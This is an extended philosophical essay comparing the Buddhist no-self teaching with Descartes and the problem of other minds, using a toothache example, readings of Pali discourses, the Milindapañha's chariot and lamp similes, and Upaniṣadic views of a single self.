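# Anattā (No-Self) and the Boundary Between Minds

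## The other-minds problem and the Cartesian self

Anattā (Pali; *anātman* in Sanskrit), usually translated as "no-self", is the Buddhist teaching that nothing in or behind a person is a lasting, independent owner or controller of experience. Buddhists who hold it accept that people think, remember and suffer, but deny that a separate self has the thoughts and undergoes the suffering. They describe a person instead as a stream of bodily and mental events, each of which arises from earlier ones.

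Western philosophers have long described a gap between one mind and another. Each person seems to know her own thoughts and feelings directly, and other people's only through what they say and do. The *other-minds problem* is the question of how anyone can know, or even conceive, that there are minds besides her own. Its modern form owes most to the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650), who argued that he was a thinking substance, distinct from his body and better known to him than any body could be. Lähteenmäki, Marrama and Sinokki (2025) observe in *Cartesianism and Philosophy of Mind* that even philosophers who reject Cartesian views still use questions and notions that Descartes shaped.

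If the Buddhists are right that there is no such self, the gap between minds might be an illusion, or it might remain, since much of it may never have depended on a self. To tell which, one has to work out which parts of the gap depend on a self.

### A toothache and three questions

Suppose Ben has a toothache and Anna is sitting across the table from him. He holds his jaw, winces when he drinks and says that his tooth hurts. Ben knows he is in pain because he feels it, but Anna has to infer it from his wince, his words and perhaps an X-ray. She could be wrong because Ben is exaggerating to get out of a dinner. It is also possible in principle that Ben has never felt anything, and that his body only behaves as though he did.

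Anita Avramides, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, calls the everyday doubt a "thin" sceptical problem and the strange one a "thick" problem. The thick one leads to *solipsism*, the view that only my own mind exists, or that mine is the only one I can know to exist. Neither more evidence of the usual kind nor telepathy would help against it. If Anna came to feel Ben's ache, she would have an ache of her own and still not feel his. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer concluded that telepathy is in this respect "no better than the telephone". Ayer also compared other minds with the past. A person who now has to infer a past event could have lived earlier and watched it, but Anna could not have been Ben.

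The problem also has a conceptual version. If Anna learned what a toothache is only from having toothaches, it is unclear how she can even think of an ache she does not feel. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, the word "pain" means "my pain" to a thoroughgoing solipsist, for whom talk of Ben's pain makes no sense.

Three questions tangle together in this small scene:

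1. **Knowledge.** How can Anna's mind know Ben's, or form an idea of it?
2. **Individuation.** What makes the two minds two? Anna and Ben might have toothaches on the same afternoon that felt exactly alike, and there would still be two aches. Something should account for that.
3. **Moral difference.** Does the fact that the ache is Ben's give Anna less reason to do something about it than she would have if it were hers?

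An answer to one of these need not settle the others. Anna might be certain that Ben is in pain and not care, or she might fetch him an aspirin even though she cannot refute solipsism. Two minds might have full access to each other and still be separate minds. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell argued that the sceptic misunderstands her own worry. He held that the basic relation between people is acknowledgement, which Anna shows in how she treats Ben, and that acknowledging him differs from knowing a fact about him.

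### From doubt to a thinking substance

Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) describes six days of solitary thinking. On the first day he resolves to set aside every belief he has any reason to doubt. His senses have deceived him before, he has no certain way to tell waking from dreaming, and a powerful deceiver could have made him believe in a sky, an earth and his own hands when none of them exists.

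In the Second Meditation, Descartes finds that the deceiver cannot trick him about his own existence. He has to exist to be tricked, so "I am, I exist" is true every time he says or thinks it. Philosophers call this the *cogito*, after the Latin for "I think". But he can be sure of existing only for as long as he is thinking. If he stopped, he allows, he might cease to exist altogether.

He then asks what this "I" is. He reviews what he used to believe about himself, including his face, his limbs, and the nourishment, walking and sensing that he had credited to his soul. He sets aside whatever needs a body, since the deceiver could be faking the body. Only thinking cannot be separated from him. He concludes that he is, strictly speaking, a thing that thinks, and under "thinking" he includes doubting, understanding, willing, imagining and seeming to perceive. He adds that the same "I" does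 all of these, which he finds too obvious to need an explanation.

Critics have challenged this step more than any other. The doubt shows that thinking is occurring, but it doesn't show that a single thing does the thinking, or that this thing lasts from one thought to the next. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, remarked that one ought to say "it thinks" in the way one says "it is lightning". Buddhists had raised related objections long before, and David Hume raised his own in 1739. Descartes relies on an older principle, visible in the Sixth Meditation, that activities such as imagining and feeling cannot exist apart from a substance to which they belong. Anyone who accepts this principle can infer a thinker directly from a thought, but the cogito gives no independent support for the principle.

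In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes argues that his mind is distinct from his body and can exist without it. He reasons that God could bring about anything that Descartes clearly and distinctly understands, just as he understands it. So if he can clearly and distinctly understand one thing without another, God could make them exist apart, which means they are distinct things. He has a clear and distinct idea of himself as something that thinks and takes up no space, and of body as something that takes up space and does not think. The French theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that things someone can conceive separately may be inseparable in fact. A person can clearly understand that a triangle is right-angled and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, although no right-angled triangle could be without that property.

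Descartes uses "distinct" in a technical sense. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), quoted in Cottingham (1996), he writes that a real distinction, strictly speaking, holds only between two or more substances. He argues in the same passage that each of us can, in thought, exclude from himself every other substance, whether it thinks or takes up space, and so is really distinct from every other thinking substance and from every body. His answer to the individuation question is therefore that Anna and Ben are two minds because they are two substances.

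Descartes thought that the mind is closely bound up with the body, not merely present in it as a sailor is in a ship. A sailor sees damage to the hull, whereas a person feels pain when their body is damaged. On this account, a toothache is what that close union feels like to the mind.

### Hats, coats and talking machines

Descartes brings up other people in the Second Meditation, while thinking about a piece of wax. The wax melts, loses its scent and changes shape, yet he judges that it is the same wax, and he concludes that he grasps what it is with his mind, not his eyes. Ordinary language obscures this, because people say that they *see* the wax. He likewise says that he sees men crossing the street, though he sees only hats and coats that might conceal automata (self-moving machines), and he judges that they are men.

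The other, earlier passage is in Part Five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), where Descartes describes the living body as a machine made by God, far better arranged than anything people could build. He thinks that we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape from the animal, but that a machine in human form would fail two tests. It might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when touched in a certain place, but he denies that it could arrange words in varied ways to reply fittingly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human beings can. It might also do some things as well as we do or better, but it would fail at others, showing that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and without understanding. Both tests rest on Descartes's view of reason as a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, while a bodily organ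 needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. Cottingham, in *Immaterial soul and embodied human being*, quotes Descartes's comparison of the body to a clock, an artificial fountain or a mill, each of which does only the work that its parts allow.

Oddly, Ben's cry of pain at his toothache doesn't count as evidence of a mind under Descartes's tests, because the machine in the *Discourse* can cry out too. Ben passes because he can talk about his tooth, answer an unexpected question about it and change the subject. Descartes's evidence for other minds is evidence of reasoning, so it supports the belief that Ben is in pain only indirectly.

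### Which steps open the gap

Descartes's reasoning puts distance between minds in several places, and the places bear on different questions.

One feature of the Cartesian self is private access. The cogito makes a person's own mind the first and surest thing she knows, and she knows it without inference. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who mocked the Cartesian picture as "the Ghost in the Machine", complained that it leaves the workings of each mind hidden from everybody but its owner. Engelland (2016), in *Perceiving Other Animate Minds in Augustine*, quotes Ryle's further point that, on this picture, observation could never confirm an inference from another person's movements to her thoughts. Private access bears on how we know other minds, but it does not obviously require a thinking substance. The experiences in a bare series could also be directly present only within that series,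 and known elsewhere only through words and behaviour.

Cartesians distinguish minds by giving each its own substance, but this explains less than it first appears to. Two coins from the same mint differ at least in location, whereas a mind, on the conception criticized in *Cartesian Minds*, is a simple, immaterial particular with no position in space. If Anna's and Ben's minds contained exactly the same thoughts, a Cartesian could say that they were two substances but could not point to anything that made them two. Still, this is an answer to the question of what makes minds distinct, and a philosopher who rejects the substances needs another.

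If a human body is a machine that could in principle run without a mind, then a wince is only evidence of pain, and Anna has to infer the pain from it. Engelland contrasts this view with that of Augustine, the Christian thinker who wrote around 400 and whom many scholars read as a forerunner of Descartes. On Engelland's reading, Augustine thought that a mind is aware of itself as giving life to a body, and that people therefore perceive other minds in the movements of other living bodies, without inference. Descartes could not explain our knowledge of other minds this way because he no longer counted nourishment and movement among the soul's functions. Several twentieth-century philosophers tried to restore the idea that we perceive other minds directly. Max Scheler held that we are directly acquainted with another person's joy in her laughter, and John McDowell that we can literally perceive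 in someone's face that he is in pain. McDowell's critics object that faces can deceive. He answers that a deceptive face does not show that we fail to perceive pain in an honest one. Neither he nor Scheler needed to deny that selves exist in order to narrow the gap in our knowledge of other minds.

Neither the cogito nor the real distinction implies that Anna should care less about Ben's ache than about her own. That conclusion requires the further premise that a person has a special reason to relieve whatever pain belongs to the substance that she is. Some later Buddhist authors attack this premise.

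### Did Descartes see a problem?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Other Minds*, the lines of Descartes that writers on other minds quote most often are those about the hats and coats. The passage is weak evidence that he was worried about other minds. He uses it to show that seeing involves judging, then returns to the wax without asking whether the men in the street might really be machines. *Is the Problem of Other Minds Present in the Philosophy of R. Descartes?* also concludes that the passage does not acknowledge the problem, but shows that one can generate the problem from Descartes's works.

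A passage in the Third Meditation is more telling. Descartes notes that he could have formed his ideas of other people from his ideas of himself, bodies and God, even if there were no other people in the world. So his idea of Ben does not prove that Ben exists. Henkel (2012), in *How to Avoid Solipsism While Remaining an Idealist*, holds that Descartes saw the threat plainly and that the whole point of going on past the Second Meditation was to escape it. The text supports this well, since Descartes says that unless he finds an idea he could not have caused himself, he will have no argument for the existence of anything else. But the idea he finds is that of God. He then argues that God, who is no deceiver, would not let him be wrong about the existence of bodies. The *Meditations* contains no argument from human bodies to human minds, so Descartes can conclude that he is not alone in the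 universe, but he has no proof that Ben has a mind.

Manning (2012), in *Descartes, Other Minds and Impossible Human Bodies*, offers an explanation for the missing argument. The Cambridge philosopher Henry More once asked Descartes how we know that infants have minds, given that they cannot talk. Descartes appealed to natural facts about where human bodies come from, not to the language test. Manning infers that, for Descartes, a living human body always comes with a mind, so doubt about other minds could only be part of the general doubt about the external world. A separate problem of other minds requires both the idea that a mind knows itself directly and the idea that a human body could live and function without a mind. Manning finds only the first idea in Descartes, but both in Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes who probably wrote the first book devoted to doubt about other minds.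 The talking machine of the *Discourse* seems hard to reconcile with this reading, since it has a human shape but no mind. On Manning's reading, Descartes could reply that a built copy is not a living human body, and his expectation that the copy would fail the tests supports this reply.

Philosophers who study the wider history tend to trace the problem to Descartes's framework rather than to any one passage. Avramides's book *Other Minds* (2001), as a 2003 review in *Philosophical Books* summarises it, traces the problem to the demon doubt, which separates experience from everything outside it. Hacker, in *Other minds, other people, and human opacity* (2023), finds no such problem in ancient philosophy and ties its rise to the early modern "veil of ideas", the view that a person is only ever aware of her own ideas. Some of Descartes's immediate successors raised narrower problems. Nicolas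 Malebranche took for granted that other people have minds and wondered whether their sensations matched his own, and John Locke asked whether a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another.

The most defensible reading is that Descartes supplied the premises of the other-minds problem but did not treat other human minds as a problem in its own right. He also relied on God to guarantee that he was not radically deceived. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, few modern philosophers rely on God in this way, and those who keep the Cartesian picture of consciousness without God no longer have that guarantee.

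### The argument from analogy

It was Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher of common sense, who in the eighteenth century made the charge explicit: follow Descartes's assumptions through Malebranche, Locke, George Berkeley and Hume, and you end in solipsism. John Stuart Mill replied in 1865 on behalf of the Cartesian framework. Mill held that people know some truths directly, through consciousness, and the rest by inference from those. Other minds fall among the rest. Put in terms of the toothache, Mill's inference has this shape:

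1. Anna knows from her own case that certain conditions of her body, such as a decayed tooth, come before feelings of pain.
2. She knows from her own case that such feelings cause outward signs, such as wincing and complaining.
3. Ben has a body like hers, and he shows the same signs.
4. So, probably, a feeling like hers comes between the tooth and the wince in Ben too.

The best-known objection is that this generalises from one case, since Anna has observed the middle link in only one person. It would be bad reasoning to open one box, find a coin in it and conclude that a million unopened boxes also contain coins.

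Ayer defended the argument by counting each of Anna's many pains as an instance of the link. But all of these instances come from Anna, and the question is whether Anna is typical. Alec Hyslop has a better reply. He concedes that "like effects have like causes" is a bad principle, since a purely physical process could produce Ben's wince. He relies instead on the principle that like causes have like effects. Anna learns that states of her body cause her pain, and if nature is uniform, similar states of Ben's body will cause pain in Ben. One well-understood case can be enough to establish a causal link, as it often is in a laboratory. In *Analogies and Other Minds*, Benham similarly argues that analogies are well suited to drawing conclusions from a single instance, though he grants that this does not remove every difficulty. Hyslop's version assumes that minds depend on bodies in a lawlike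 way. Someone who agrees with Descartes that the two could exist apart has to add that in nature they never do.

Other critics observe that Anna could never check the conclusion, even in principle. Hyslop and Frank Jackson answer that nobody could refute it either. Norman Malcolm, an American student of Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a deeper objection by rejecting the opening words of the first premise. If Anna learned what pain is only "from her own case", Malcolm thought, she would have no concept of pain that could apply to Ben, so she could not even consider how probable his pain is.

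Many philosophers now prefer to say that Ben's pain is the best explanation of what he does, much as electrons are the best explanation of what physicists observe. David Chalmers, a philosopher of consciousness, thinks this is about as good a solution as anyone will get. But it may still depend on Mill's appeal to one's own experience. Andrew Melnyk has argued that Ben's behaviour would not make pain the best explanation unless Anna already knew from her own experience what sort of thing to look for.

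### The Buddhist terms

Mill's argument has a precedent in India. The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti inferred other minds from speech and action without believing in a self. He and other Buddhists used a vocabulary that replaces the Cartesian substance piece by piece.

Buddhists analyse a person into five kinds of event, called the *aggregates* (Pali *khandha*, Sanskrit *skandha*). *Form* is the physical body. *Feeling* is the pleasant, painful or neutral tone of an experience. *Perception* is recognising something as this or that. *Volitional formations* are intentions, habits and the other states that shape what a person does. *Consciousness* is awareness of an object. In Ben's case the decayed tooth falls under form, the hurt under feeling, the recognition that this is a toothache under perception, the urge to hold his jaw under volitional formations, and the awareness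 of it all under consciousness. According to the no-self doctrine, none of the five, and nothing beyond them, is a lasting Ben who owns the rest.

*Dependent arising* is the principle that each event occurs because of other events and ceases when they cease. The pain of a toothache depends on the tooth, the nerve, attention and much else, and it stops when enough of these conditions cease. A Buddhist asks what the pain depends on, whereas Descartes would have asked what substance it belongs to.

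A *mind-stream* (*santāna*), a causally connected series of momentary mental events, takes the place of the lasting mind. In the Third Meditation, Descartes also divides a life into innumerable parts, but he holds that none depends on the others and concludes that God must in effect create him anew at each moment. Buddhists who held that mental events are momentary thought instead that each moment gives rise to the next, so the series needs neither an underlying substance nor a creator to sustain it.

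*Conventional truth* is what is true given useful ways of speaking, and *ultimate truth* is what is true of the basic constituents of reality. Buddhist schools disagree about what those constituents are, and some deny that there are any. When Anna says "Ben has a toothache", what she says is conventionally true. On the simplest version of the distinction, the ultimate description would mention neither Ben nor Anna. It would include a painful feeling, which depends on a damaged tooth and earlier mental events, and the worry that arises as Anna watches Ben. The *bundling problem* is to explain, without appealing to an owner, why the painful feeling occurs in the same stream of mental events as the memory of a missed dental appointment, while the worry occurs in a different stream.

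## The early Buddhist discourses on self and others

The Pali Canon, the scripture of the Theravāda school, is the oldest complete record of the Buddha's teaching. Its discourses (*suttas*) report conversations between the Buddha, who taught in northern India around the fifth century BCE, and monks, nuns, kings and rival ascetics. He discusses at length what a person may call "I" or "mine", and in several conversations he considers other people alongside oneself. He does not take up the sceptic's doubt about whether other people have minds.

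### Two arguments about the aggregates

According to tradition, the Buddha gave his second discourse, the Anattalakkhaṇa Sutta, to his first five disciples in a deer park near Benares, and all five attained liberation as they listened. Its subject is whether any of the five aggregates is a self. Bhikkhu Bodhi, an American monk and translator, finds two arguments in it, as he explains in a note to Dhamma.gift's *The Characteristic of Nonself*. One concerns control:

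1. If the body were self, it would not lead to affliction, and a person could decide how it should be.
2. The body does lead to affliction, and nobody can simply decide how it should be.
3. So the body is not self.

The Buddha applies the same argument to feeling, perception, volitional formations and consciousness. For example, if the pain in Ben's tooth were his self, he could stop it at will.

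The control the Buddha has in mind is a ruler's power to get what he commands. In the Cūḷasaccaka Sutta, where the Buddha argues the point at greater length, a debater named Saccaka claims that the aggregates are his self. The Buddha asks him whether a king can execute or banish people in his own realm, and Saccaka agrees that he can. The Buddha then asks whether Saccaka has that kind of power over his own body, and Saccaka eventually admits that he does not. Ben doesn't have that power over his pain either. He can only act on its causes, for example by taking an aspirin, and his dentist can do that better than he can.

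Scholars disagree about whose idea of the self this argument is meant to refute. Steven Collins thinks it is the Brahmin idea that the self (*ātman*) is a small reflection of the force that governs the universe. Wynne (2011), in *The ātman and its negation*, replies that the Buddha is asking whether the aggregates themselves make up a self, and does not address the idea of a controller behind them. Wynne's reading fits the wording better, since the premise begins "if form were self". But the argument also somewhat weakens the idea of a hidden controller, since a controller that cannot stop a toothache has little control.

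The other argument, which is far more common in the discourses, concerns impermanence:

1. The body is impermanent.
2. Whatever is impermanent is suffering.
3. It is not fitting to regard what is impermanent, suffering and subject to change as "mine", as what "I am" or as "my self".
4. So it is not fitting to regard the body in this way.

N. K. G. Mendis translates *dukkha*, the Pali word in the second premise, as "unsatisfactory" in Access to Insight's *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta*. This is weaker than "painful", which would make the premise sound false, since not every passing thing hurts. Wynne also prefers the weaker sense, on which the point is only that nothing enduring can be found in the aggregates.

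The third premise matters more. K. R. Norman pointed out that the monks could agree to it only if they already took a self to be permanent and blissful, as the ātman is in the Upaniṣads, the Brahmin texts on the nature of the self. The argument would then have no force against someone who thinks the self changes. Wynne accepts that the Buddha borrows the Upaniṣadic standard, but thinks he uses it for a more general enquiry into what a person intrinsically is. It makes good sense to ask whether Ben is his body, but little sense to ask whether his body is the essence of the cosmos.

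Ṭhānissaro Bhikkhu, an American monk of the Thai forest tradition, offers a different interpretation in *The Limits of Description*. He denies that the Buddha ever defined a self as permanent. The Canon mentions many teachers who thought that the self was finite or perished at death, and the Buddha held that they were clinging to a self too. Ṭhānissaro prefers the translation "inconstant" to "impermanent" and takes the question of what is fitting to be about value, in that unreliable things are not worth identifying with. In his reading of a related argument, the eye is not the self because people can observe it arising and passing away, and no self could watch its own beginning and end. This interpretation no longer assumes that a self must last forever, but it does assume that the self is whatever does the watching.

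Both arguments concern only the aggregates, so a self might still exist outside them. The Buddha considers this possibility in the Mahānidāna Sutta, which Wynne regards as the strongest evidence that the early teaching leaves no room for a self. Suppose someone says that his self is beyond all feeling. The Buddha asks whether the thought "I am" could occur where there was no feeling, and his attendant Ānanda answers that it could not. Suppose someone else says that his self is distinct from feeling but is what feels. The Buddha asks whether that person could still think "I am this" if all feeling ceased, and Ānanda again says no.

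The self that feels is the closest thing in the discourses to Descartes's thinking substance. Descartes granted that he could be certain of his existence only while he was thinking, and still concluded that he was a thing that thinks. The Buddha starts from a similar dependence, that of the thought "I am" on feeling, and concludes that it is not suitable to regard the subject of feeling as a self. A Cartesian could answer that only the *thought* depends on feeling, and that a subject might survive without thinking it. Vasubandhu, in the fourth or fifth century CE, attempted a systematic refutation of any such self, and Hume reported looking for one in himself and finding only perceptions.

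### Not yours, nor anyone else's

In Dhamma.gift's *Not Yours*, the Buddha tells his monks that the body "is not yours, nor does it belong to others", so the fact that it isn't yours doesn't mean it is someone else's. According to the ancient Pali commentary, the body is not yours because there is no self for it to belong to, and it is not anyone else's because other people have no self either. The teaching therefore applies equally to oneself and others.

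The Buddha adds that the body is "old kamma", which the commentary takes to mean that past intentional action produced it. A Buddhist can thus call a tooth Ben's because of this particular history, without supposing that anyone owns it. This assumes that Ben's tooth and Anna's have separate histories, and the Buddha does not say here what makes them separate.

At the end of the Anattalakkhaṇa Sutta, the Buddha extends the lesson to every feeling, "internal or external", and says a monk should regard each as not mine. The instruction has a point for external feelings, even though Anna never thought that Ben's ache was hers, because people do extend the word "mine" to others and then withdraw it. Ṭhānissaro gives an example in Tricycle's *Did the Buddha Really Teach That There Is No Self?* (2026). A boy runs down the street to protect his little sister from bullies. When she takes his toy trucks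 at home and won't return them, she is no longer *his* sister but "the other". On this view, people are always redrawing the line between self and other to suit their interests, and the Buddha asks them to notice this.

In a verse from the Udāna, a collection of short sayings, the Buddha describes people as obsessed with the notion "I" and attached to the notion "another". Wynne, who translates it, explains that someone who has removed this "barb" no longer thinks "I am acting" or "another is acting", so the two notions disappear together.

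In the early discourses, a person can lose the sense of being a self and still have a mind separate from other minds. The monk Sāriputta tells Ānanda that he passes through deep states of meditation without ever thinking that he is attaining them. Ānanda explains that Sāriputta long ago destroyed the tendency to think in terms of "I" and "mine." Yet Sāriputta still says "I" in the ordinary way, and he can report which states he went through, drawing on his own memories and not Ānanda's.

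"Oneself" and "another" appear again in Dhamma.gift's *The Naked Ascetic Kassapa*. Kassapa stops the Buddha on his alms round and asks in turn whether suffering is created by oneself, by another, by both, or by neither, meaning that it arises by chance. The Buddha says no each time. Kassapa then asks whether there is no suffering, or whether the Buddha fails to see it. The Buddha replies that there is suffering and that he sees it.

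The Buddha rejects both assumptions behind the question. If the person who does a deed is also the one who later suffers for it, then a single being has existed from the beginning, which is *eternalism*. If they are two different people, then the agent has been cut off and someone else suffers, which is *annihilationism*. He avoids both views by reciting the chain of dependent arising, which runs from ignorance through volitional formations, consciousness, feeling and craving to ageing and death. According to the commentary, he describes causes and effects here, but no agent and no one who undergoes them.

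The question in this exchange is whether the person who suffers the result of a deed, perhaps in a later life, is the one who did it or an "other". It does not concern two neighbours such as Ben and Anna, so the discourse does not teach that Ben's suffering is no more his than Anna's. It weakens the link between Ben now and Ben later, and some later Buddhists asked what follows for the link between Ben and Anna.

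### Knowing another's mind

In *The Fruits of the Contemplative Life*, King Ajātasattu asks the Buddha what visible benefits the monastic life brings. Near the end of a long list, the Buddha says that a monk with very deep concentration can know the minds of other beings, recognising a mind with passion as one with passion and a distracted mind as distracted. He compares the monk to a young person who looks in a clear mirror and sees whether their face has a spot.

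On this description, a trained monk could know about Ben's toothache without inferring it from the wince. But he would know Ben's mind as Ben's, and, as with Ayer's telepathy, it would still be a different mind from his own. The Buddha does not say that the monk comes to have the other person's passion himself, or that the two minds become one. The passage also doesn't explain how the monk can tell that he isn't imagining things, which a sceptic would want to know.

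The Satipaṭṭhāna Sutta, the Buddha's best-known instructions on mindfulness, contains a more ordinary exercise. The Buddha tells monks to contemplate feelings "internally", "externally" and both. According to the Vibhaṅga, an early analytical work in the Canon, contemplating feelings externally means knowing that another person is feeling pleasure or pain. The Buddha does not explain how to do this, and an ordinary meditator presumably relies on what she sees and hears. He evidently expects her to be able to tell that someone else is in pain, and to attend to that pain as she does to her own, noticing that it has arisen and that it will pass.

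The discourses therefore assume that minds are distinct and that one mind can know another, without arguing for either. The nun Vajirā relies on both assumptions in a story that contains the most explicit denial of a self in the Pali discourses. In Dhamma.gift's *Vajira*, she is sitting under a tree when a voice asks who made this being and where it will cease. She wonders whether the speaker is human, then realises that it is Māra, the tempter of Buddhist legend, trying to frighten her out of her concentration. She tells him that there is no being to be found here. Māra realises that she knows him, and he disappears. Vajirā denies that there are beings, but she still accepts that someone is speaking to her and recognises his intention.

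### Did the Buddha deny the self?

In three verses, Vajirā replies that what Māra takes for a being is a "heap of sheer formations". People use the term "a being" by convention when the aggregates are present, just as they use the word "chariot" for an assemblage of parts. She says that only suffering arises and passes away.

The Buddha himself is more guarded. In Dhamma.gift's *Ānanda*, a wanderer named Vacchagotta asks him whether there is a self, then whether there is no self, and the Buddha stays silent both times. After Vacchagotta leaves, the Buddha explains to Ānanda that saying there is a self would have sided with the eternalists and clashed with the knowledge that "all phenomena are nonself". Saying there is no self would have sided with the annihilationists, and it would have confused Vacchagotta further, because he would have thought he had lost the self he once had.

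Ṭhānissaro takes the silence at face value. In *The Not-self Strategy*, which he first wrote in 1993, he argues that the teaching is a technique for letting go, not an answer to the question whether there is a self. For most of the path, a practitioner treats whatever helps her, such as her resolve to practise, as "self" and whatever gets in the way as "not-self". At the end she lets go of both perceptions, as a traveller leaves a raft behind after crossing a river. Ṭhānissaro also cites a discourse in which the Buddha lists both "I have a self" and "I have no self" among the views that entangle people who brood on whether they exist. In *Sister Vajirā*, he reads Vajirā's story the same way, writing that she deals with a distracting question by recognising that its terms are only terms. The philosopher Miri Albahari has also defended the view that anattā is a practical strategy.

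Bhikkhu Bodhi's *Anattā as Strategy and Ontology* argues instead that the strategy works because it corrects a mistake about the nature of things. A man who takes a rope for a snake calms down when he sees that it is a rope, but seeing it that way would not help for long if it really were a snake. In his note on Vacchagotta, Bodhi also rejects the idea that the Buddha kept quiet to protect some transcendent self. The phrase "all phenomena" covers nirvana as well as everything conditioned, so the teaching that all phenomena are not-self rules out a transcendent self too.

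Ṭhānissaro answers that the Buddha's statements are true only within limits, and that a person on the verge of awakening must give up even correct views. His most interesting objection concerns the *arahant*, a person who has attained liberation. Bodhi, as Ṭhānissaro presents him, holds that the aggregates are what a person is, even though they are not a self. The aggregates end when an arahant dies, so the arahant would then cease to exist, a view the Buddha condemned. A defender of Bodhi could borrow a reply from Mark Siderits, who thinks the Buddha refused to say what becomes of an arahant because "arahant" is only a convenient label for a series of aggregates, and no person ever existed who could be annihilated.

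Wynne asks why, if belief in a self causes suffering and there is no self, the Buddha would not simply say so on some suitable occasion. Tact might explain his silence with the confused Vacchagotta, but not his caution in the Mahānidāna Sutta, where he concludes only that it is "not suitable" to think that one has a self. Wynne finds an answer in the Brahmajāla Sutta, in which the Buddha traces sixty-two views about the self and the world to the conditions of sense experience. On Wynne's reading, the Buddha thought that the notions of "self" and "existence" both depend on the workings of an ordinary mind. If so, neither "the self exists" nor "the self does not exist" can be an ultimate truth. Wynne thinks that later Buddhists, at the stage to which Vajirā's verses belong, came to treat the aggregates as real components of the world, searched them for a self, and reported that there was none.

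The chronology is the weak point of Wynne's argument. He himself dates the verses to within about 150 years of the Buddha's death, and he has few texts from which to reconstruct a change of doctrine. He allows that the blunt denial might instead have come from a small group of early monks and nuns. His evidence that the denial is rare in the early discourses is stronger.

The reasons that the Buddha gives Ānanda are better evidence, and they slightly favour Bodhi. Either answer would have meant siding with teachers he disagreed with, but only "there is a self" would have contradicted something he knew. He avoided saying "there is no self" because Vacchagotta would have concluded that he himself used to have a self. If Ṭhānissaro is right, nobody can use no-self as a premise to prove that Anna and Ben are not really separate. The teaching would only be advice to Anna to stop clinging to whatever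 she takes as herself.

### The chariot and the lamp

The *Milindapañha* ("Questions of Milinda"), a Buddhist work from around the beginning of the Common Era, discusses Vajirā's chariot at greater length. It presents conversations between the monk Nāgasena and King Milinda. Historians identify Milinda with Menander, a Greek king who ruled in north-western India in the second century BCE.

When Milinda asks his name, the monk says that people call him Nāgasena, but that this is only a name and there is no person to be found. The astonished king asks who, then, wears the robes and practises meditation, and whether someone who killed Nāgasena would be innocent of murder. He asks whether Nāgasena is any part of the body, any of the five aggregates, all the aggregates together, or something apart from them. Nāgasena says no every time, and Milinda concludes that the monk has lied, because there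 is no Nāgasena.

Nāgasena asks how the king travelled, and Milinda says that he came in a chariot. Nāgasena asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels or the yoke, whether it is all of them together, or whether it is something apart from them. Milinda says no to each question, presumably rejecting "all together" because a pile of the same parts would not be a chariot. Nāgasena says that the king must be lying too. Milinda protests that people use the word "chariot" in dependence on the pole, the axle, the wheels and the other parts. Nāgasena agrees, and says that people likewise use "Nāgasena" in dependence on the parts of the body and the aggregates. He then quotes Vajirā's verse.

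The chariot simile shows how a name can be used properly without standing for something beyond the parts, but it does not show that no such thing exists. Descartes held that a mind, unlike a body, has no parts, so he would have rejected the comparison. The simile also does little to explain what makes two people distinct. Two chariots differ because their wheels and axles are in different places, but it is much less clear where a feeling is, or what would make it belong to one collection of parts rather than another.

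The simile of the lamp concerns whether a person remains the same over time. Milinda asks whether a person who is reborn is the same person or another, and Nāgasena replies, "neither the same nor another". He asks the king whether he is the same as the baby he once was, and Milinda says that he is another. Nāgasena objects that the king would then have no mother, since the woman who bore the baby bore somebody else, and that a man whose hands are cut off for a crime would not be the man who committed it. He then asks Milinda to think of a lamp that burns all night. The flame in the last watch of the night is not the same as the flame in the first, but the light depends on the same lamp all night. Nāgasena says that a person's life continues in the same way, with one event arising as another ceases.

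In "neither the same nor another," "another" means a person with no connection to the first. No single flame lasts through the night, but the last flame came from the first. Nāgasena uses this idea to preserve moral responsibility. A man who steals mangoes cannot escape punishment by arguing that they are not the ones the owner planted, since they grew from those. In the same way, a person does not escape the results of his deeds just because the aggregates that suffer them are new.

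The formula applies less well to two people on the same evening. The flames of two lamps are two flames, and Nāgasena would presumably say the same of Ben and Anna. But to show how rebirth can occur although nothing passes over, he compares it to lighting one lamp from another, and to Milinda learning a verse from his teacher as a boy. In both cases the causal link runs from one lamp or person to another. The boy's knowledge of the verse came from the teacher's, yet nobody thinks that the boy was a continuation of the teacher. Anna's worry comes from Ben's toothache in much the same way. If each person is a series of events that arise from earlier ones, something must distinguish the causal links *within* a series from those between people. Nāgasena does not say what it is, but Vasubandhu later tried to.

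### One self or none

Long before the *Milindapañha*, some Brahmins had questioned the boundary between people by teaching that there is only one self. In the Bṛhadāraṇyaka Upaniṣad, the sage Yājñavalkya describes the ātman as an "unseen seer", the inner subject of perception. According to Wynne, it resembles the Cartesian mind in being a spiritual substance and the true subject of experience. But Descartes held that each person has a separate self, whereas Yājñavalkya identifies the ātman with *brahman*, the essence of the cosmos, and says that apart from this self there is no other who sees, hears or thinks.

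Yājñavalkya tells his wife Maitreyī that a wife loves her husband, and a husband his wife, for the sake of the self. One person sees and hears another where there seems to be a second thing, but once everything has become the self, there is nobody else to see. He asks how anyone could perceive the perceiver. On this view, the other-minds problem does not arise, because there are no other minds. The view also gives Anna a reason to help Ben, because the same self is in both of them.

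The Buddha treats the idea that the self is identical with the cosmos as one more view of self to abandon, and in one discourse he calls it an utterly foolish teaching. Popular accounts sometimes confuse this idea with his own teaching, as though losing the self meant discovering that everyone is one. His argument in the Mahānidāna Sutta suggests why he rejects it. Nobody could think "I am" in a state without any feeling, so it is hard to see why Anna should call a self beyond all feeling *her* self. By the same reasoning, a self that was equally Ben's would not be hers in particular. Wynne thinks that the early Upaniṣads resolved this difficulty "mystically", through meditation rather than argument. He also finds that the Buddha's examples closely match an older conversation in the Chāndogya Upaniṣad, in which the god Indra complains that a self in dreamless sleep doesn't even know itself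 as "I am this". Indra's teacher replies that the true self is the inner perceiver, an idea the Buddha also rejects.

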